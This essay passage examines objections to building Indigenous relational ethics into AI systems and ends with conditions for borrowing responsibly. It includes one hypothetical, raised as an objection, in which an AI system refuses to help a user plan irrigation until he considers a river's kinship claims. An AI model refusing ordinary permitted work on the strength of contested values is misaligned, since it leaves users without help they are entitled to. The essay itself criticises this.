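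Much of *Decolonization is not a metaphor* describes "settler moves to innocence", Tuck and Yang's term for ways settlers relieve their guilt without giving up land or power. One is to treat a change of consciousness as the whole task of decolonization. Another is the fantasy of adoption, as in novels where a dying Indian passes his heritage to a white friend. A technology company can make both moves, the first by training its staff in relational thinking and the second by describing its product as kin.

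As an objection to AI ethics, the argument runs as follows:

1. A settler society owes Indigenous peoples land.
2. Guilt about this debt is part of what presses people to pay it.
3. An ethics checklist with Indigenous values relieves some of the guilt, at far less cost than land.
4. So the checklist makes it less likely that anyone will return the land.

The third step is doubtful. Psychologists have found mixed evidence that people who do one good deed feel freer to skip the next. Some people who learn to think of a river as a relative probably become more eager to return the land along its banks. The New Zealand Parliament recognised the Whanganui River's standing and transferred the Crown's parts of the riverbed in the same Act.

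But institutions can make the substitution without feeling guilty. Andrea Sullivan-Clarke, a Muscogee philosopher at the University of Windsor, gives an example in the American Philosophical Association's 2020 newsletter. Since 2015 many Canadian schools and universities have opened their day or meetings by acknowledging whose land they stand on. In 2016 Indigenous leaders in Labrador went on hunger strike over the Muskrat Falls dam, because flooded soil releases mercury into the fish and seal that people eat. The government had not properly consulted them. Sullivan-Clarke quotes the essayist Stephen Marche, who says that Canadians want to atone for a crime "while [we're] still in the middle of committing it".

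Defenders of the checklist can reply that it need not compete with claims to land. A fire agency that asks before it uses a nation's knowledge is doing something right, and telling the agency to stop asking until Parliament settles the land claim would be strange. Many debts also don't involve land. Whoever compensates Māori speakers for recordings in a training set has to deal with them as speakers, and the descendants of enslaved Africans whom Lebrón Ortiz describes can't identify specific land they are owed.

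Sullivan-Clarke's later essay, in the American Philosophical Association's 2023 issue, suggests how both sides could be right. She says hiring more Indigenous researchers or writing new curricula is "socially just, but not decolonial". On this view, the fire agency should go ahead but not call its work decolonisation. Tuck and Yang therefore have a strong case against using that label, and against any company that offers an ethics code in answer to a land claim. But they give no reason to reject a code that isn't used to answer such a claim.

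### What thousands of peoples have in common

The political theorists David Chandler and Julian Reid criticize admirers of Indigenous thought. They argue that scholars and policymakers used to treat Indigenous peoples as survivors from the past and now treat them as guides to the future, who already know how to live on a damaged planet. In their view, this merges many peoples into a single figure. It also praises that figure for resilience, which draws attention away from who caused the damage and suits governments that would rather have people adapt to harm than prevent it.

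Raymond Pierotti, a Native wildlife biologist, responds to the objection that these frameworks merge distinct Indigenous philosophies. Allen (2021) reports in *Indigenous Epistemologies of North America* that Pierotti knows how much Indian nations differ because he taught for many years at Haskell Indian Nations University in Kansas. Pierotti finds that they differ in the details of their beliefs but much less "in the principles that underlie their philosophical beliefs". He thinks people who deny any shared philosophy stop others from noticing it.

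Allen, a non-Indigenous philosopher, adds that colonisation was mostly responsible for breaking Native North America into separate tribes, so Indigenous thinkers have reason to resist the assumption that anything "pan-Indian" must be a mistake. This is only partly convincing. Governments did divide peoples and draw reserve boundaries, but speakers of Cree, Navajo and Haida could not understand one another even before Europeans arrived. Pierotti's experience at Haskell is better evidence, but it covers North America and gives much less support to his claim that almost all Indigenous peoples share some themes.

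One of Pierotti's own examples shows the limits of a shared principle. Marine biologists in Alaska could not explain why beluga whales entered some rivers and avoided others. A Yupiaq man told them that the avoided rivers had beaver dams upstream, which kept salmon from their spawning grounds, and that the whales followed the salmon. Many peoples might share the principle of looking for connections between creatures, but nobody could have learned about the beavers from that principle alone. The man knew about them because he knew those rivers.

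In a 2023 essay, Sullivan-Clarke draws a practical rule from differences like these. She says researchers may speak of Indigenous people in general when a real similarity matters to the question, as in a study of health disparities that needs a large enough sample. They should use a narrower term when the answer depends on a people's own relations, such as those of the Makah with whales, the Ojibwe with wild rice, or the Muscogee with turtles.

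By this rule, a company could reasonably adopt a general practice of asking peoples before it uses their data, but it could not assume that they will all give the same answer. Even careful writers such as Lawres and Sanger, who want to correct the neglect of Native philosophers, overgeneralize when they write that virtually all of these philosophers agree that a shared substance or power connects everything. Anyone who relied on that summary would miss how the Ojibwe view that Hallowell describes, with its inner vital parts, differs from Burkhart's.

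Pierotti's defence doesn't answer the charge of romanticising, because people can idealise a philosophy that really is shared. A better reply is that the Indigenous authors don't sound like Chandler and Reid's resilient figure. Cordova conceded that the Aztecs and Incas seem to have had slaves. Deloria wrote about the sum total of relationships, but he was also a lawyer who wrote about broken treaties. A borrower who quotes him on relationships and leaves out the treaties is romanticising. Chandler and Reid's criticism therefore fits much of the admiring talk, but they are wrong if they mean that anyone who learns from Deloria must end up praising endurance.

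### Concepts that travel

Borrowers who credit a single people and meet their obligations to that people can still get the concept wrong. O'Loughlin asked non-Sámi people not to copy the gifts at siedis, because they would be attending to someone else's relations. In the same 2024 issue, Wehrheim adds that the copied gesture would be empty as well as arrogant, because they lack the relationship from which a meaningful gesture could grow.

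Allen makes a similar point about knowledge. He uses "ceremonial knowledge" for what a community knows about its land and keeps alive through its ceremonies, including mundane things such as how to pick a root. He holds that someone with no history in the community can't acquire it. In another of his examples, the Yup'ik of southwest Alaska can tell which way is south by looking at a cottonwood, because rain on the south wind keeps that side of the trunk free of moss. The rule is of little use elsewhere.

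Allen seems to overstate his case. People who have never been to Alaska can understand the cottonwood rule and even use it on a visit, though they can't expect it to work at home. Moral concepts are harder to test, because misusing one has no consequence as obvious as getting lost in the woods.

Borrowing a word can leave part of its concept behind. James Cook's crews brought home the Tongan word *tapu* in the 1770s, and "taboo" is now an ordinary and useful English word for something that people must not do or mention. But a ceremony can lift the tapu from a place, and English speakers have no ceremony that makes a taboo subject safe.

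The best-known case of borrowing in computing is Ubuntu, an operating system first released in 2004 by Canonical, which the South African entrepreneur Mark Shuttleworth founded. The name has some justification, since anyone may use, copy and change the software for free, and volunteers around the world help to improve it and answer beginners' questions. A defender could say that this puts the idea that "a person is a person through other persons" into practice better than most philosophy papers do.

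Canonical named its operating system Ubuntu, but the name did not commit the company to anything. In 2012 a new version began sending what people typed into the desktop search box to Canonical's servers, so that it could show them products from Amazon alongside their own files. Users could turn this off, but many of them would not have known it was on. After years of protest the company stopped doing it by default. The critics objected mainly on grounds of privacy. Hardly anyone needed Menkiti or Gyekye to make that objection, and it would have been much the same if the system had had another name.

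This suggests that a borrowed concept can be judged fairly, like any other proposal, by the reasons the borrower gives for it. An idea detached from its language and land may still be good, as with free software, but the borrower can no longer rely on the authority of the people he took it from. The objection from detachment is decisive against a company that wants the respect people feel for an old tradition while it alone decides what the tradition requires.

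### Users who don't believe it

The objections so far are about treating Indigenous peoples badly. Another is that non-Indigenous people may find the frameworks too unfamiliar. In the American Philosophical Association's 2023 issue, Ryan Mulloy, an Ojibwe student, describes an environmental ethics class that O'Loughlin taught at the University of Minnesota, which began with Whyte on kinship and reciprocity. Mulloy thought the ideas were "too strange" for his classmates rather than too difficult, and one told him how hard it was to imagine a truly reciprocal relationship with anything that isn't human.

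That student will use AI systems for the rest of his life. Suppose a company builds kinship with rivers into one of them, so that it refuses to help him plan an irrigation scheme until he has considered what the river is owed. He can fairly ask why he should obey a rule whose reasons he can't believe. Rawls and other liberal philosophers hold that people who impose rules on one another should be able to justify them with reasons that all could accept. Kinship with a river doesn't seem to be such a reason.

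One reply is that Western ethics also rests on disputed beliefs. European human rights law begins from human dignity, which philosophers have never agreed how to explain. The reply is fair up to a point, but there are fewer separate grounds for believing in the dignity of a rock than in human dignity. People accept human dignity for many reasons, including Christianity, Kant's philosophy and fellow feeling, and someone who rejects one can still accept another.

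A better reply is that much of what the Indigenous authors ask for can be justified in several ways. The Havasupai dispute was about using people's blood for purposes they had not agreed to, which a reader can condemn without holding any view about relational personhood. Rawls called it an "overlapping consensus" when people accept the same rule for different reasons.

Most of the duties in the working group's guidelines and Kite's procedure fall on builders because of something the builders have done, such as taking water or using recordings. Builders can owe these duties without sharing the beliefs behind them, just as a borrower owes money back even if he doesn't share the lender's religion. A company that comes into a nation's territory can also follow that nation's protocol without believing what the elders believe.

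Some duties still depend on the metaphysics alone, such as Miller's duty to a river that everyone affected has agreed to let a company drain. The sceptical student still has no reason to accept these duties, but a society can adopt them by a fair procedure. New Zealand's officials have to recognise Te Awa Tupua whether or not they think a river can be an ancestor, and people who object can vote for a different Parliament. Users can't vote on a company's terms of service, so a company shouldn't impose contested kinship duties on them, although it may accept such duties for itself. Dissenters within a community need the same protection from its own system as outsiders do.

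### A billion users

A company that accepts the duties still has to work out how to fulfil them. Leroy Little Bear, whom Allen quotes, says that his people's knowledge is "only good for Blackfoot territory". He adds that it may apply elsewhere, but the Blackfoot don't assume it does. Allen also tells of a Cree elder whom a court asked to swear to tell the truth about the effects of a proposed hydroelectric scheme. After the translator explained that truth holds for everyone, the elder said that he couldn't promise to tell it, and "I can only tell you what I know". People this careful about generalising are unlikely to write rules for a billion strangers. Lewis and his co-authors say in their 2018 essay on kinship with machines that they don't know whether their frameworks scale.

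Allen questions the contrast behind this objection. He argues that scientific knowledge is local too, because an experiment works only where people have the right instruments, materials and skills. Scientists get the same result in Tokyo and Toronto because they build nearly the same laboratory in both. They can recreate the conditions they need elsewhere, whereas a woman who gathers medicinal plants can't use her knowledge away from home.

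Software spreads in the same way. A model gives the same answers everywhere because companies have built similar data centres and phones for it to run on, making its users' surroundings alike in the few respects the software needs. So having a billion users is not evidence that one set of rules suits them all.

Still, the practical difficulty is serious. The UN counts about 5,000 Indigenous peoples. If a company sent a team to spend three months with each, the work would take 1,250 team-years. A hundred teams would need twelve and a half years, and the company would have replaced the product many times by then. Three months is also short by Kite's or Whyte's standards.

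The calculation holds only if the company owes the same thing to every people. On the relational accounts, it owes more where it has done more, so it has particular duties to peoples in places where it takes water or its suppliers mine, and to those whose recordings and texts it has used. That may still be hundreds of relationships, but large companies already manage thousands of suppliers and negotiate with hundreds of local governments because they have to.

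O'Loughlin's view gives a workable approach for users everywhere else. The company can forbid exploitation in every country and have the system tell users whose land they are on and whom they might ask. But a rule against exploiting people hardly needs an Indigenous source. Most of what is distinctive in the frameworks belongs to particular places and is lost when a company builds it into a uniform product for everyone. The scale objection therefore defeats the idea of one relational AI for the world, but it does not remove a company's duties regarding the particular rivers and lands it uses.

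### Three conditions for borrowing well

Wehrheim argues in her 2024 article that a Western philosopher can write ethically about Indigenous philosophies if she uses them to learn how to live where she is. Wehrheim has never lived any Indigenous people's relationship with its land, but she thinks this lack can be useful because it pushes her to form relationships with the animals and plants near her in Europe. She expects this to take practice, just as London taxi drivers' brains change only after they have driven the streets for a long time. She also compares it to jazz, in which a player learns a tune in order to improvise on it. She quotes the storyteller Lindsay Keegitah Borrows, who said "I don't want to steal the story from you" when she declined to explain a story she had just told.

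This condition answers the objections from detachment and scale, since the learner copies nothing and claims nothing about other places. It is weaker against the objection from extraction, because a company could plant an orchard beside its headquarters and believe it had learned from Indigenous thought without ever hearing from an Indigenous person. Wehrheim adds that disrespect must end and that Indigenous experts must have a real hearing, but nobody in her account has the power to tell the learner to stop.

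Sullivan-Clarke's conditions are stricter. In her 2020 article, she treats a land acknowledgement as what the British philosopher J. L. Austin called a performative utterance, one that does something by being said, as when a couple say "I do". Austin noted that such utterances can misfire in the wrong circumstances, so saying "I do" outside a wedding ceremony doesn't marry anyone.

She finds that some acknowledgements fail because they leave out the harm. A Toronto school district names the Toronto Purchase without saying that in 1787 the Crown obtained 250,000 acres for goods that included 2,000 gun flints, ten dozen mirrors and 96 gallons of rum. Goshen College in Indiana thanks the people who have cared for the land "throughout the generations". She points out that this would seem to include the firms that polluted its groundwater. Other acknowledgements are too general. Sullivan-Clarke's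 own example is the American Philosophical Association's statement, which organisers can read out at a conference in any city because it names no people and no place.

She asks decolonial allies, meaning outsiders who want an invested relationship with Indigenous people, to do the research themselves and write their own statement. They should name whom they have harmed, find out where those people are now, and act on what they learn. She also describes epistemic refusal as a form of resistance and of respect. An ally who asks for knowledge has to be able to accept a refusal. In her 2023 essay she adds that research about First Nations and American Indians should be done by the communities themselves or under their sovereign oversight.

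People who call for Indigenous leadership seem to disagree with Sullivan-Clarke about who should draft land acknowledgements. Hayden King, an Anishinaabe writer, helped to draft one for what was then Ryerson University in Toronto, and later regretted it. The university had been in a hurry, and he thought the script let people skip the work of learning about their neighbours. Sullivan-Clarke concludes that institutions shouldn't leave the drafting to Indigenous people. But if outsiders do all the drafting, they also decide what the acknowledgement says.

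The conflict disappears if we separate labour from authority. At Ryerson, Indigenous staff did the labour of writing a text that the university would own and use. Under full Indigenous leadership, the community decides whether there will be a project and can end it, while the outsiders pay for the time this takes and do their own background research.

PRATEC, an organisation in the Peruvian Andes that Wehrheim describes, shows what can happen when Indigenous people establish their own authority before choosing partners. Its founders, academics of Indigenous origin, found it impossible to keep working with Western institutions on Western terms. They left and independently taught courses about Andean relationships with the land. They chose partners only later, from a position of strength, and the courses became an accredited master's programme.

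The three conditions compare as follows:

| Condition | What the borrower does | What it answers best | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from one's own locality (Wehrheim) | Forms relationships with the land and people nearby, and copies no one's customs | Detachment and scale | The borrower alone judges whether she has learned anything |
| Allyship that accepts refusal (Sullivan-Clarke) | Does the research, names particular peoples and harms, acts on them, and takes no for an answer | Homogenising and substitution | A sincere ally may still control the budget |
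| Indigenous leadership with authority and funding | Hands over decisions and pays for the work | Extraction | The funder can withdraw, or choose a leader whom the people did not choose |

None of these replaces the others. Indigenous leadership is the hardest for a company to fake, because it shows in contracts and budgets. But it also raises the question of who speaks for a people, as the Wet'suwet'en case did. A company that appoints one friendly adviser and calls this Indigenous leadership has done little more than cite Indigenous thought.

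### Testing a corporate principle

A hypothetical company whose chatbot has a billion users publishes this principle: "Inspired by Indigenous wisdom, we build AI that honours all our relations and the next seven generations."

The company's statement fails nearly every test. It doesn't name the people whose ideas it borrows. Burkhart ties the Lakota phrase behind "all our relations" to a physical land base, but the company mentions no land. Companies often quote the rule about seven generations without saying whose it is. Kite describes it as Lakota, while many writers trace it to the Haudenosaunee. The company credits no author, so Todd could object as she did to Latour. It has also taken only the part of each tradition that flatters it, as Chandler and Reid would expect.

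The principle also misfires in Sullivan-Clarke's sense. Others can hold a speaker to a promise, but nobody could show that this company had broken its word. If the company meant what it says about seven generations, someone there could say what will happen to its used processors in 2200 and who will pay.

Suppose the company's staff now follow the three conditions. They look at where the company operates and find that its largest data centre draws water from a river in one nation's territory. They read the treaty and the history of the site before they ask the nation for anything. Then they ask whether the nation wants to deal with them at all, and they pay for the lawyers and hydrologists it chooses. After two years of talks, the company replaces its principle with this one: "At this site, the nation's water office decides when the river is too low for us. We stop drawing water when it tells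 us to, and we fund the office for as long as we operate here."

The second version is less exciting but much better. It meets the objection from scale because it applies to one river, and the objection from justification because it binds only the company. Anyone can check whether the pumps stopped. The nation could base its decisions on kinship with the river, on the treaty or on fish counts, without explaining its philosophy to the company's users. The company shouldn't call this arrangement decolonisation, since no land has changed hands.

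It also contains no Indigenous concept. If the company learned from Miller that it could owe something to a river, or from Kite that it should ask before building, it can credit them by name. But if the nation doesn't want its values in the company's publicity, the company should leave them out and keep funding the water office.
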